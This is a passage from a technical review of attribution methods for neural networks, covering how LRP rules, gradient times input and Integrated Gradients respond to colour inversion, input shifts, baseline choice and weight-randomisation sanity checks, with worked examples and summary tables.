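| LRP-alpha-beta | 0.6 and 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.94 |
| Deconvolution | 3 and 3 | 1 | 3 and 3 | 1 |
| LRP with a flat first layer | 0.15 and 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 1 |

Each pixel's total is the sum of its absolute scores over the three channels. LRP-alpha-beta gives each pixel the same total in both pairs, as an edge-sensitive method should. Within each pixel, though, it shifts a large part of the score from lightness to hue and saturation when the pair gets darker. Its RIL changes nearly as much as LRP-epsilon's. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as LRP-epsilon here.

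Whether LRP-alpha-beta counts as value-sensitive therefore depends on whether one compares pixels or channels. In a map with one score per pixel, the effect between channels mostly disappears because the software adds up the channels. The effect remains when one compares the channels themselves, for instance to find out whether a network relies on colour or on lightness. The same would apply to any data where several different measurements enter the same first-layer unit.

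### The rule for the first layer

The lightness study also helps with a question the paper leaves open, which is what rule each layer got under LRP-alpha-beta. Clark and colleagues report only that they used the default values. According to Zennit's documentation, these defaults apply to the rule for a single layer and don't determine which rules the other layers get.

Zennit offers two ready-made combinations with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, one with the flat rule in the first layer and one without. The choice matters for the inverted colours, because the flat rule would give a network and its exact counterpart identical maps. The rise on the watermark would then reflect the flat rule and the upper layers, not how LRP-alpha-beta treats pixels.

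The first layer can't have used the flat rule in the lightness study. That rule gives all three channels of a pixel equal scores, so the RIL would be exactly 1 for every picture and every network, but the published RIL under LRP-alpha-beta rose and fell with lightness. The watermark experiment presumably used the same settings, although its networks had a different architecture.

It is unclear whether the fully connected layers used LRP-epsilon or LRP-alpha-beta, but the prediction for inverted colours is the same either way, because each rule passes the same relevance to the first layer in both encodings.

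Another rule would have kept the advantages of the flat rule without fixing the RIL. The *w-square rule*, as defined in Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the documentation of another software library, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\,R_j.$$

The formula doesn't use pixel values, and squaring removes the sign change caused by inversion, so the scores are the same in both encodings. A channel with larger weights still gets a larger share, so the RIL could rise above 1 in a network that had learned to rely on lightness. The smaller pixel values of a dark picture would not in themselves lower the RIL.

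## Shifted, dark and zero-valued inputs

Before colour inversion, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used a simpler test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of every image and adjusted the network so that its outputs stayed the same. Several attribution maps changed anyway. Later studies found related faults with zero-valued shapes, dark objects and baselines of different colours. They also raise the question of whether these faults come from multiplying by the input or only from using zero as the reference.

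### A shift that the first layer cancels

Suppose someone adds a fixed pattern $m$ to every image. A first-layer unit still computes the same sum if its bias changes from $b$ to $b - \sum_i w_i m_i$:

$$\sum_i w_i (x_i + m_i) + \Big(b - \sum_i w_i m_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

Every later layer then receives the same values as before. The weights haven't changed, so the gradient is the same too. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attribution map should also stay the same, and they call this requirement *input invariance*.

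The test used MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits in white on black. The network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each and classified 98.3% of the pictures correctly. Pixel values ranged from 0 for black to 1 for white in the original encoding, and from −1 to 0 in the shifted one.

| Method | Map after the shift |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Same |
| Guided backpropagation | Same |
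| Gradient times input | Different |
| LRP with signed shares, as in LRP-epsilon | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same |
| PatternAttribution | Same |

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues define the black baseline as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, which is 0 before the shift and −1 after it, so the distance between image and baseline stays the same. With a zero baseline, that distance changes, because zero is black before the shift and white after it. PatternAttribution takes its reference from how inputs and unit outputs vary together in the training data, which adding a constant doesn't affect.

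The shift of −1 is closely related to colour inversion, because $x - 1 = -(1 - x)$, so each shifted pixel is the inverted pixel with a minus sign. For the edge unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and the pixels $(0.9, 0.3)$, the shifted pixels are $(-0.1, -0.7)$, and gradient times input gives $(-0.1, 0.7)$, the same as after colour inversion. LRP-alpha-beta also gives the same scores as before, $(-0.6, 1.2)$, because the products of weights and pixel values are the same. So for a network and its exact counterpart, the two tests are equivalent for every method in the comparison by Clark and colleagues, apart from the sign of the deconvolution scores. Kindermans and colleagues did not test deconvolution or LRP-alpha-beta. They also compared the maps only by eye and used no convolutional layers, but this hardly weakens their result, which follows from the formulas.

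A uniform black baseline doesn't help against every shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to all the images, the pattern appeared in the maps from Integrated Gradients with either baseline. They then worked backwards from a map they wanted. For a chosen image $x$ with gradient $g$ and a desired map $\hat{s}$, the shift

$$m_i = \frac{\hat{s}_i}{g_i} - x_i$$

turns the pixel into $\hat{s}_i / g_i$, so gradient times input returns $\hat{s}_i$. They used a hand-drawn cat as the desired map and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3, so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, LRP and both versions of Integrated Gradients then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

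This is a serious problem for gradient times input and LRP-epsilon, which have no baseline to adjust. It is less serious for Integrated Gradients, because the user can shift the baseline along with the images. Kindermans and colleagues point out that normalising the data can prevent the failure if it counters the particular shift. For example, subtracting each pixel's training average removes any constant pattern, including the cat.

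### Shapes whose pixels are zero

Geoscientists routinely shift data by a constant, for example when they convert temperatures from kelvin to degrees Celsius. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) repeated the test on a convolutional network, using a task for which they could work out the correct attributions in advance.

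Each synthetic image has 65 by 65 pixels and contains circular and square frames, with a value of 1 on the frames and 0 elsewhere. The network classifies images by which kind of frame covers more pixels. If the baseline is a blank image, each pixel of a square frame contributes 1 to the difference in area, each pixel of a circular frame contributes −1, and the background contributes 0. Mamalakis and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 images so that it would learn this function almost perfectly, and it classified just over 99% of the test images correctly.

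The middle column of the table gives the approximate correlation between each map and the correct attributions in the paper's example images. The last column shows whether subtracting 1 from all pixels and adjusting the biases changed the map.

| Method | Correlation with correct attributions | Map after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.5–0.6 | Different |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5–0.6 | Different |
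| LRP with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 0.1–0.2 | Different |
| LRP with signed shares in fully connected layers and $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 | Different |
| Same combination, with the flat rule in the lowest layers | 0.7 | Similar |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Similar |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 | Similar |

Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values layer by layer and accounts for the range of the training data. LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ has a low correlation because it gives every pixel the sign of the output, so circles and squares both count as evidence for the same class. A measure based on absolute scores, such as the RIW, would not detect that error.

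After the shift, the frames have the value 0 and the background has the value −1. Most of the affected methods then marked the perimeter of the frames but assigned no attribution to the frames themselves. Mamalakis and colleagues call this fault "ignorant to zero input".

A small example shows why the marks move. A row of pixels has a single 1, the line, on a background of 0, and a network adds up the absolute differences between neighbours, giving an output of 2. Gradient times input gives the line a score of 2 and its neighbours 0. After the shift, the line has the value 0 and its neighbours −1, so the line scores 0 and each neighbour scores 1. LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the same scores as gradient times input in both encodings, whereas the flat rule gives the line 1 and each neighbour 0.5 in both.

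This complicates the division into value-sensitive and edge-sensitive methods in two ways. First, a value-sensitive method can draw an outline if the shape has the value 0, so someone who compared only the shifted maps with an edge filter could easily mistake gradient times input for an edge detector. Second, LRP-alpha-beta also behaves like gradient times input when pixels are exactly zero, and it depends less on raw values only where both sides of an edge are non-zero.

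Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a new network on the shifted images and got very similar maps, so the result doesn't depend on adjusting the biases by hand.

But whether the shifted maps are wrong depends on the baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues calculated the correct attributions for the shifted images from a baseline of −1, which is the blank image in the new encoding. A method with a zero baseline compares the picture with one in which every pixel has the value of a frame, so it makes sense that the frames don't contribute to the difference. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge this by suggesting that readers treat such maps as explanations relative to an all-zero image. In their summary table, they also mark Integrated Gradients as free of the fault, since users can choose another baseline.

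Zero is sometimes an acceptable reference. Mamalakis and colleagues note that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP with signed shares might do well in shallow, fully connected networks for physical problems where a zero carries no information. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) describes their earlier benchmark with known attributions for such a network.

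The flat rule fixed the problem but loses detail. Mamalakis and colleagues recommend it only for users who need a coarse picture. The rule also assumes that the pattern of relevance in higher layers is sound.

Mamalakis and colleagues then tested the methods on real climate simulations, for which nobody knows the correct attributions. They used a network that counted atmospheric rivers, which are long narrow bands of water vapour, and it got 62% of the test cases right. The maps from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP with signed shares were too noisy to interpret. This network was almost twice as deep as the one for the frames, and gradients tend to become noisier with depth. So avoiding zero-valued inputs wouldn't be enough to make these methods useful in a deeper network.

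### Black boxes, sunglasses and grey owls

The same fault affects dark objects in ordinary photographs. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (Brocki and Chung, 2020) examines Rectified Gradients, a method that works backward from the output, discards weak signals at each layer, and multiplies the result by the pixel values.

Brocki and Chung took 4,000 photographs, put a black box on a random half of them, and trained a small convolutional network to detect the box, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. Only the box distinguished the two groups, so an accurate map should mark it. Rectified Gradients gave every pixel inside the boxes a score of exactly 0. When Brocki and Chung left out the final multiplication, the boxes appeared in the maps.

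They found the same pattern with photographs of faces. In maps for the concept "eyeglasses", Rectified Gradients marked the skin around dark sunglasses but not the glasses. This example is more realistic but less conclusive, because nobody knows how much the network relied on the dark lenses rather than their outline.

Brocki and Chung say that LRP has the same bias, but they tested only Rectified Gradients. The formulas in the earlier sections support this claim for purely black pixels, since every method Clark and colleagues compared except deconvolution normally gives a pixel encoded as 0 a score of 0. The dark watermark test suggested in the previous section would therefore need a dark grey watermark. With a black one, LRP-alpha-beta would fail along with the gradient-based methods, whether or not it responds to edges.

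When a method multiplies by the input, pixels with value 0 get no attribution, and rescaling the pixels only changes which shade that affects. Many networks receive pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, so 0 is mid-grey. Brocki and Chung used such a network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, to classify great grey owls. Multiplying by the input suppressed the grey plumage, and the version without the multiplication showed the birds more fully.

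### What zero means after standardisation

A common form of rescaling is *standardisation*, which subtracts the average value $\mu$ in the training data and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Zero then stands for the average colour, so a default baseline of 0 is a uniform image in that colour rather than a black one. Pixels close to the average get low scores.

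Standardisation also removes the effect of colour inversion. Inverting a picture changes its values to $1 - x$ and their average to $1 - \mu$, so the standardised value becomes

$$\frac{(1 - x) - (1 - \mu)}{\sigma} = -z.$$

The exact counterpart network has the opposite gradient, and the two minus signs cancel in the product. All five methods would then give the same absolute scores in both encodings, apart from sampling error in GradientSHAP. The reversal that Clark and colleagues observed therefore depends on their encoding pixels from 0 to 1. The result still matters because people use that encoding with default settings, but we shouldn't expect the same reversal from a network with standardised inputs. In that network, the multiplication favours pixels that differ from the average in either direction, so a watermark of average brightness could be missing from the map however much the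 network relied on it.

### The case for multiplying

Dropping the multiplication might remove the blind spots, but the main argument against it is that a contribution only has a size relative to a reference point. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of regression in geoscience, calls attribution ill-defined without one, even for very simple models. In a linear model, for example, $w_i x_i$ is the right contribution only if the reference is 0.

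Multiplying by the distance from the baseline also ensures completeness, as the section on Integrated Gradients showed. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, note that this factor isn't arbitrary, because it follows from the same chain-rule argument. Without it, a linear model's scores add up to the sum of its coefficients, whatever the input.

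Both arguments are sound, but they only justify multiplying by the distance from some reference and give no reason to choose zero as that reference. Someone can therefore accept both arguments and still reject the maps of the black boxes.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show what happens in practice when the multiplication is missing. They generated tables of numbers from known formulas, such as

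$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise},$$

and trained fully connected networks to predict $Y$. In this formula, $X_2$ has an average of 2. The gradient gives $X_2$ a score of about 1 for every case, whatever its value. Gradient times input gives it 2 on average, and Integrated Gradients with the average input as baseline gives it 0 on average. All three describe the formula correctly. They answer different questions about it, and Koenen and Wright conclude that differences in baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods.

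A larger simulation with 12 variables and 200 repetitions measured how well each variable's scores correlated with its true effect across 1,000 test cases. Plain gradients did badly for every type of effect. Methods with a zero baseline did well for linear effects but worse for non-linear ones, especially if the data had not been centred on zero. Using the average as the baseline largely solved the problem for Integrated Gradients. LRP-alpha-beta did little better than guessing for non-linear effects.

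This test favours value-sensitive methods almost by definition. The true effect of a variable with a linear influence is its value times a constant, so a score must vary with the value to correlate with that effect. A plain gradient that correctly gives the constant slope therefore fails. The correlation is also unaffected by any constant difference between two sets of scores, so maps from different baselines count as agreeing even when they rank the features differently.

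Koenen and Wright got different results when they created 20 variables, of which only 10 affected the outcome, and checked whether each method ranked those 10 highest. Plain gradients were nearly perfect for linear effects and did very well for non-linear ones. Methods that average over many baselines were the most reliable overall, and methods that use a single baseline were clearly worse.

Dropping the multiplication therefore loses the size of a feature's contribution in a particular case but keeps much of the information about which features matter. That may be acceptable to someone looking for a shortcut, who mainly needs to know which features matter. However, the evidence comes from simulated tables without correlated features or interactions, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. A plain gradient can also miss a feature whose effect has levelled off, as in the earlier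 one-ReLU network. Averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline, without multiplying by the distance from it, avoids that problem.

Koenen and Wright also group the methods differently from Clark and colleagues. They put LRP-alpha-beta with gradient times input and LRP-epsilon because all three have a fixed, built-in reference. They group guided backpropagation with the plain gradient, and deconvolution would presumably belong there too. By this classification, deconvolution is a different kind of method from the other four, and the two LRP rules are variants of the same approach. Their simulations only partly support this, since LRP-alpha-beta's scores behaved quite differently from those of the other methods in its group.

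### Keeping only the sign

A compromise is to keep the direction of the input but not its size. Gumpfer, Prim and colleagues (2023), in *SIGNed explanations*, propose replacing the input by its sign, which turns gradient times input into

$$R_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

A bright pixel no longer scores higher than a darker one merely because its value is larger. Pixels at exactly 0 benefit only if the sign of 0 is defined as 1 or −1, because under the usual convention of $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$ they would still score 0.

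How much the remedy differs from the plain gradient depends on the encoding. If values run from 0 to 1 and zero is given a sign of 1, every sign is positive and the result is the plain gradient. With standardised values, pixels below the average get a negative sign. For example, subtracting an average of 0.5, and ignoring the standard deviation for simplicity, turns the pair $(0.9, 0.3)$ into $(0.4, -0.2)$. The edge unit then gets the scores $(1, 1)$, compared with $(1, -1)$ for the gradient and $(0.4, 0.2)$ for gradient times input. The scores $(1, 1)$ correctly show that the brightness of the first pixel and the darkness of the second both supported the output.

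The scores no longer add up to the output, and they jump when the input crosses zero. A pixel slightly above the average and another slightly below it get opposite scores even if the network treats them almost identically. The map's absolute values always equal those of the plain gradient, so a measure such as the RIW would give the same result for both.

### Baselines of other colours

Other remedies keep the multiplication but change the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to Inception V4, a large ImageNet network, with baselines of different colours. In each case, pixels of the baseline's colour disappeared from the map. With a black baseline, for example, the map for "killer whale" left out the black parts of the animal.

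A medical example illustrates the problem. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but Integrated Gradients would give it no importance if the baseline, which is meant to represent missing information, were also 0.

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternative baselines. The *maximum-distance baseline* uses, for each pixel, the permitted value furthest from the actual one, so no pixel can match its baseline. But this baseline contains a lot of information about the image, so it doesn't represent missing information. A *blurred baseline* represents missing information more naturally, but they warn that it favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes pixels that are similar to their neighbours.

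That warning has a precise connection to edge filters. Suppose the blur replaces each pixel by the average of itself and its four direct neighbours $n_1, \dots, n_4$. The distance from the baseline is then

$$x - \frac{x + n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4}{5} = -\frac{(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4) - 4x}{5},$$

which is the output of the Laplace filter divided by −5. With this baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies its averaged gradient by an edge map instead of by a copy of the image. A wider blur also keeps larger structures, but the principle is the same. The remedy thus replaces a bias towards raw values with a bias towards contrast, and neither bias comes from the network.

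The table shows the remedies applied to the edge unit, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The blurred baseline sets both pixels to their average. The sign of 0 counts as 1.

| Reference or remedy | Pixels (0.9, 0.3) | Same pixels after colour inversion | Faint edge (0.9, 0.85) | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | (0.9, −0.3) | (−0.1, 0.7) | (0.9, −0.85) | Yes |
| Mid-grey baseline | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, −0.35) | Yes |
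| Average over black and white baselines | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, −0.35) | Yes |
| Maximum-distance baseline | (0.34, 0.26) | (0.34, 0.26) | (0.9, −0.85) | Yes |
| Blurred baseline | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.025, 0.025) | Yes |
| Plain gradient | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | No |
| Gradient times sign | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | No |

All the remedies make the absolute scores independent of the encoding. But with a grey or maximum-distance baseline, a faint edge in a bright area still gets higher scores than a strong edge. Only the blurred baseline gives both sides of an edge equal scores that grow with the edge's contrast. Integrated Gradients can therefore fall into either group, depending on its baseline.

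Averaging over several baselines avoids choosing a single colour. A single random baseline has blind spots wherever its pixels happen to match the image, and averaging over many draws removes them. Expected gradients does this with training images, but it is slower. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, for the same number of samples, the scores from expected gradients summed to a value further from the correct total than those from Integrated Gradients. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients also often scores irrelevant background too highly.

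### Choosing between baselines

Recent work mostly agrees that zero is a poor default for images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it "often pathological", partly because the path from a zero image begins with pictures unlike any in the training data. Training does not constrain the network's gradients on those pictures, but the gradients still count towards the scores. The average image is closer to real images but can still be highly untypical. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also warns about average states that never occur in nature, but it sees an advantage in choosing an explicit baseline, which makes clear what question the map answers.

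For some tasks, it may be better to compare the input with a specific class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) does this for microscope slides of tissue, using samples from the opposite class as the baseline, so the map for a slide with a tumour shows how it differs from healthy tissue. An average over the whole dataset would tend to be skewed towards the more common class. The method needs labelled examples, and its maps explain only the contrast between the two classes.

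*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three common baselines. It measures faithfulness with DiffID, the difference between a score for inserting pixels in order of importance and a score for deleting them. On 500 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy, which is nearly double the zero-baseline score. The paper's own method, which doesn't follow a straight line from baseline to image, scored between 0.314 and 0.345 with the same three baselines.

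Tests of this kind can't settle which baseline is best, however, because they need a baseline of their own. To delete a pixel, the software has to replace it with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this replacement value changes which attribution method wins, even for linear models. The reason is easy to see. If the software replaces pixel $i$ by the value $c_i$, the output of a linear model falls by

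$$w_i(x_i - c_i).$$

If deleted pixels are set to $c$, the output falls fastest when pixels are deleted in order of their Integrated Gradients scores for the baseline $c$. Setting deleted pixels to 0 therefore favours attribution with a zero baseline, and *Back to the Baseline* proves that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are then among the optimal methods. Replacing deleted pixels with random noise makes other methods optimal.

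Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in their tests on 1,000 images. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels, baselines drawn from training images or from uniform noise did best, but the blurred baseline caught up when they removed pixels by blurring.

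## Edge filters, randomised networks and known ground truth as controls

Deletion tests need a replacement value for the deleted pixels, and that value can decide which method ranks best. Other tests avoid this choice. One compares a method's maps with the output of an edge filter, which involves no learning. If the two are very similar, the maps may reflect the image rather than anything the network learned. The same concern applies if a map stays much the same after researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers. On synthetic images, researchers can also check a map against the pixels they know indicate the class.

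These tests check whether a map depends on what the network learned. They don't by themselves distinguish raw pixel values from edges, because a map that looks like a faint copy of the photograph would persist after the weights are randomised just as well as one that looks like an outline drawing.

### Destroying the weights from the top down

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started with Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time, from the output down to the pixels, in 17 stages. After each stage of this *cascading randomisation*, they compared the new map with the original one, using four measures:

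- the rank correlation of the signed scores, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels;
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average, spread and pattern of scores in small windows;
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps.

The plain gradient's map changed substantially, but under Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights. These maps also stayed similar to the originals as measured by the rank correlation of absolute scores, SSIM and edge histograms. The rank correlation of signed scores, however, fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

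Guided backpropagation, a close relative of deconvolution, seemed to do far worse, with maps that did not change at any stage of the randomisation. In one example, its map for an X-ray of a child's hand looked virtually the same for a trained network and a completely random one. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Their corrected maps still didn't change when only the last layer was random.

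In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained small networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new pictures. Their Integrated Gradients maps changed sign in many places but still clearly showed the handwritten digits, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps for legitimate explanations.

The 2018 tests didn't include deconvolution, GradientSHAP or LRP-alpha-beta, and LRP-epsilon appeared only in an additional test on handwritten digits.

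### Why the picture survives and the signs don't

Adebayo and colleagues traced the surviving structure to the multiplication by the input. They replaced the gradients with two unrelated random vectors $u$ and $v$, multiplied each by a photograph $x$, and found that the two products still resembled each other.

A short calculation shows how much similarity to expect. If the entries of $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal numbers, the signed products have a correlation of 0, because a random sign makes each pixel as likely to agree as to disagree. The absolute products share the factor $|x_i|$, and their correlation across pixels is

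$$r = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Var}(|x|)}{\mathrm{E}[x^2] - \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{E}[|x|]^2}.$$

The result depends on how the image encodes brightness. Take a white digit that covers 20% of a black picture:

| Picture and encoding | Correlation of signed products | Correlation of absolute products |
|---|---|---|
| Digit, black = 0, white = 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Same digit after colour inversion | 0 | 0.26 |
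| Same digit, black = −1, white = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph with values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The "gradients" contain no information in any row, yet the digit seems to survive randomisation well in the first encoding, poorly in the second and not at all in the third. So for methods that multiply by the input, preprocessing alone can change the outcome of a randomisation test. This kind of survival is therefore a form of value-sensitivity, even when the shape looks like an outline.

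For a linear model with random weights, the Integrated Gradients map is likewise a noisy copy of the image. (The formula that Adebayo and colleagues give for this case contains a stray factor of ½. The gradient of a linear model is constant along the path, so completeness would fail with that factor.)

### Edges from a filter that learned nothing

A plain gradient sometimes shows edges even though it isn't multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues studied a network with a single random filter, a ReLU at every position, and an output that sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform region, all units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units can change, and the gradient changes with it.

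For example, let the filter compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_k - x_{k+1})$ along a row of pixels that jumps from 0.2 to 0.9. Every unit is active except the one that straddles the jump, where $0.4 - 0.9$ is negative.

| | Dark, away from border | Dark, at border | Bright, at border | Bright, away from border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

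The gradient changes sign and peaks at the border, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. Integrated Gradients also depends on the brightness of the picture, so the even bright area scores 4.5 times as high as the even dark one, while the gradient is the same in both. A row that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 would not show up in the gradient, because every unit would stay active. A convolutional architecture is therefore biased towards some edges before any training, but a random filter detects edges much less reliably than the Laplace filter.

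Adebayo and colleagues also compared the attribution maps for Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector. By SSIM, the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to that output, and they also changed least under randomisation. When the input was multiplied by the edge detector's output, leaving only the edges, the guided backpropagation map looked much the same.

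A map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector is weak evidence against it on its own because, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge, edges can coincide with the features that seem relevant to a prediction. The evidence is stronger if the map also stays the same when the upper layers' learned weights are randomised, because such a map cannot show what those layers do with the edges.

### Two positive contributions and one negative

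Sixt and colleagues asked which backward passes ignore the later layers, and found a mathematical reason for some of them. Each step of LRP multiplies a vector of relevances by a matrix of shares, so the whole backward pass is a product of matrices, one per layer:

$$r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_n.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, LRP-alpha-beta counts only positive contributions, and no matrix has a negative entry. Multiplying by such a matrix mixes its columns in positive proportions. The possible results lie in a cone between those columns, and every further matrix makes the cone narrower. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of an endless sequence of such matrices approaches a matrix of *rank 1*, which has the form $c\,\gamma^T$. For any starting vector $v$,

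$$c\,\gamma^T v = \lambda\, c, \qquad \lambda = \gamma^T v.$$

The starting vector determines the number $\lambda$, which scales the map and may flip its sign. The pattern $c$ is the same for every class.

A network with three units per layer shows the narrowing. Each unit adds two values from the layer below and subtracts the third:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_1 - x_2).$$

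If all three inputs are 1, every unit in every layer is also 1. The table shows the relevance of the first and second outputs as it passes down through the layers.

| Layers passed | $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$: first output | $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$: second output | LRP-epsilon: first output | LRP-epsilon: second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
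| 2 | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (−1, 3, −1) | (−1, −1, 3) |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.25, 0.375) | (−5, 3, 3) | (3, −5, 3) |

The largest gap between the two maps halves at every layer when only positive contributions are used. The maps stay clearly different under LRP-epsilon because the subtractions keep their signs. In this small network, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the same scores as LRP-epsilon, so negative shares can preserve the difference between classes. The theorem doesn't establish whether they do so in a real network.

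### Which settings ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues measured the narrowing by putting two random relevance vectors into a late layer, passing them back towards the input, and computing the cosine of the angle between them after each layer. A cosine of 1 means that both vectors point the same way. They used 200 pictures each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

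| Method | Finding |
|---|---|
| LRP with signed shares, as in LRP-epsilon | Vectors don't align |
| LRP-alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | Among the fastest to align; median cosine above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| LRP-alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Vectors align, with a cosine of at least 0.99 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | Considerable alignment in ResNet-50, weaker in VGG-16 |
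| Deconvolution | Maps don't depend on the later layers; the matrix theorem doesn't apply |

For still larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the vectors stopped aligning, but the maps became rather noisy. Deconvolution needs a separate explanation because its backward ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. Sixt and colleagues refer to the image-recovery theory for this explanation. They exempt Integrated Gradients because it averages ordinary gradients.

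Two further tests, explaining a random class instead of the true one and replacing weights with random numbers, split the methods into the same two groups. In the first test, the methods whose vectors aligned gave almost identical maps for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one VGG-16 picture, the $\alpha = 1$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

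*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) repeated the cascade on VGG-16 and added deconvolution. The deconvolution maps didn't change when the higher layers' weights were randomised, and neither did the maps from a preset combination of LRP rules with the flat rule in the first layer.

The division closely matches the one from the colour experiments. LRP-epsilon and Integrated Gradients follow raw values and respond to later layers, while Deconvolution and LRP-alpha-beta don't follow raw values between pixels and are largely unaffected by later layers. The two properties are plausibly linked, because early layers detect edges and other simple patterns, and a map that only those layers shape will tend to show these. Sixt and colleagues note that such maps emphasise contours, although other researchers had found that networks trained on ImageNet rely more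 on texture than on shape.

However, the common pattern $c$ comes from whatever the lower layers detect, so the link isn't necessary. If those layers detected brightness, the maps would align on a picture of brightness.

### Depth, pooling and mixed rules

In some networks, the later layers may still affect the map that LRP-alpha-beta produces with $\alpha = 2$. Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine in a convolutional layer separately at each position, across the filters. Aligned vectors therefore mean that the later layers can no longer change the detail at a position, but they may still change how strongly the map marks one position compared with another.

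Sixt and colleagues tested the common practice of using LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers and LRP-alpha-beta in the convolutional ones, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$. Randomising the upper layers of VGG-16 did change the maps, but mostly by making some areas stronger and others weaker, with the same fine structure. In ResNet-50, even these changes largely disappeared. Its last step averages over all positions, so the backward pass starts with the same vector at every position, and a few 3 by 3 filters then mix values across the whole 7 by 7 grid.

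In the cat and dog networks from the watermark experiment, the unknown rule for the fully connected layers could determine how much the upper layers influence where LRP-alpha-beta places relevance. The watermark's RIW depends only on how relevance is distributed across the image, so a method could fail the alignment test and still produce an RIW that varies with training. Each network also learned from scratch, so their early layers differed. The drop in the LRP-alpha-beta score from 3.18 to 1.77 between training settings is therefore compatible with the alignment result.

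These findings date from 2018 to 2020 and are of only historical interest for current large models. The mathematics still applies to small convolutional networks with ReLUs.

### When a correct map should survive

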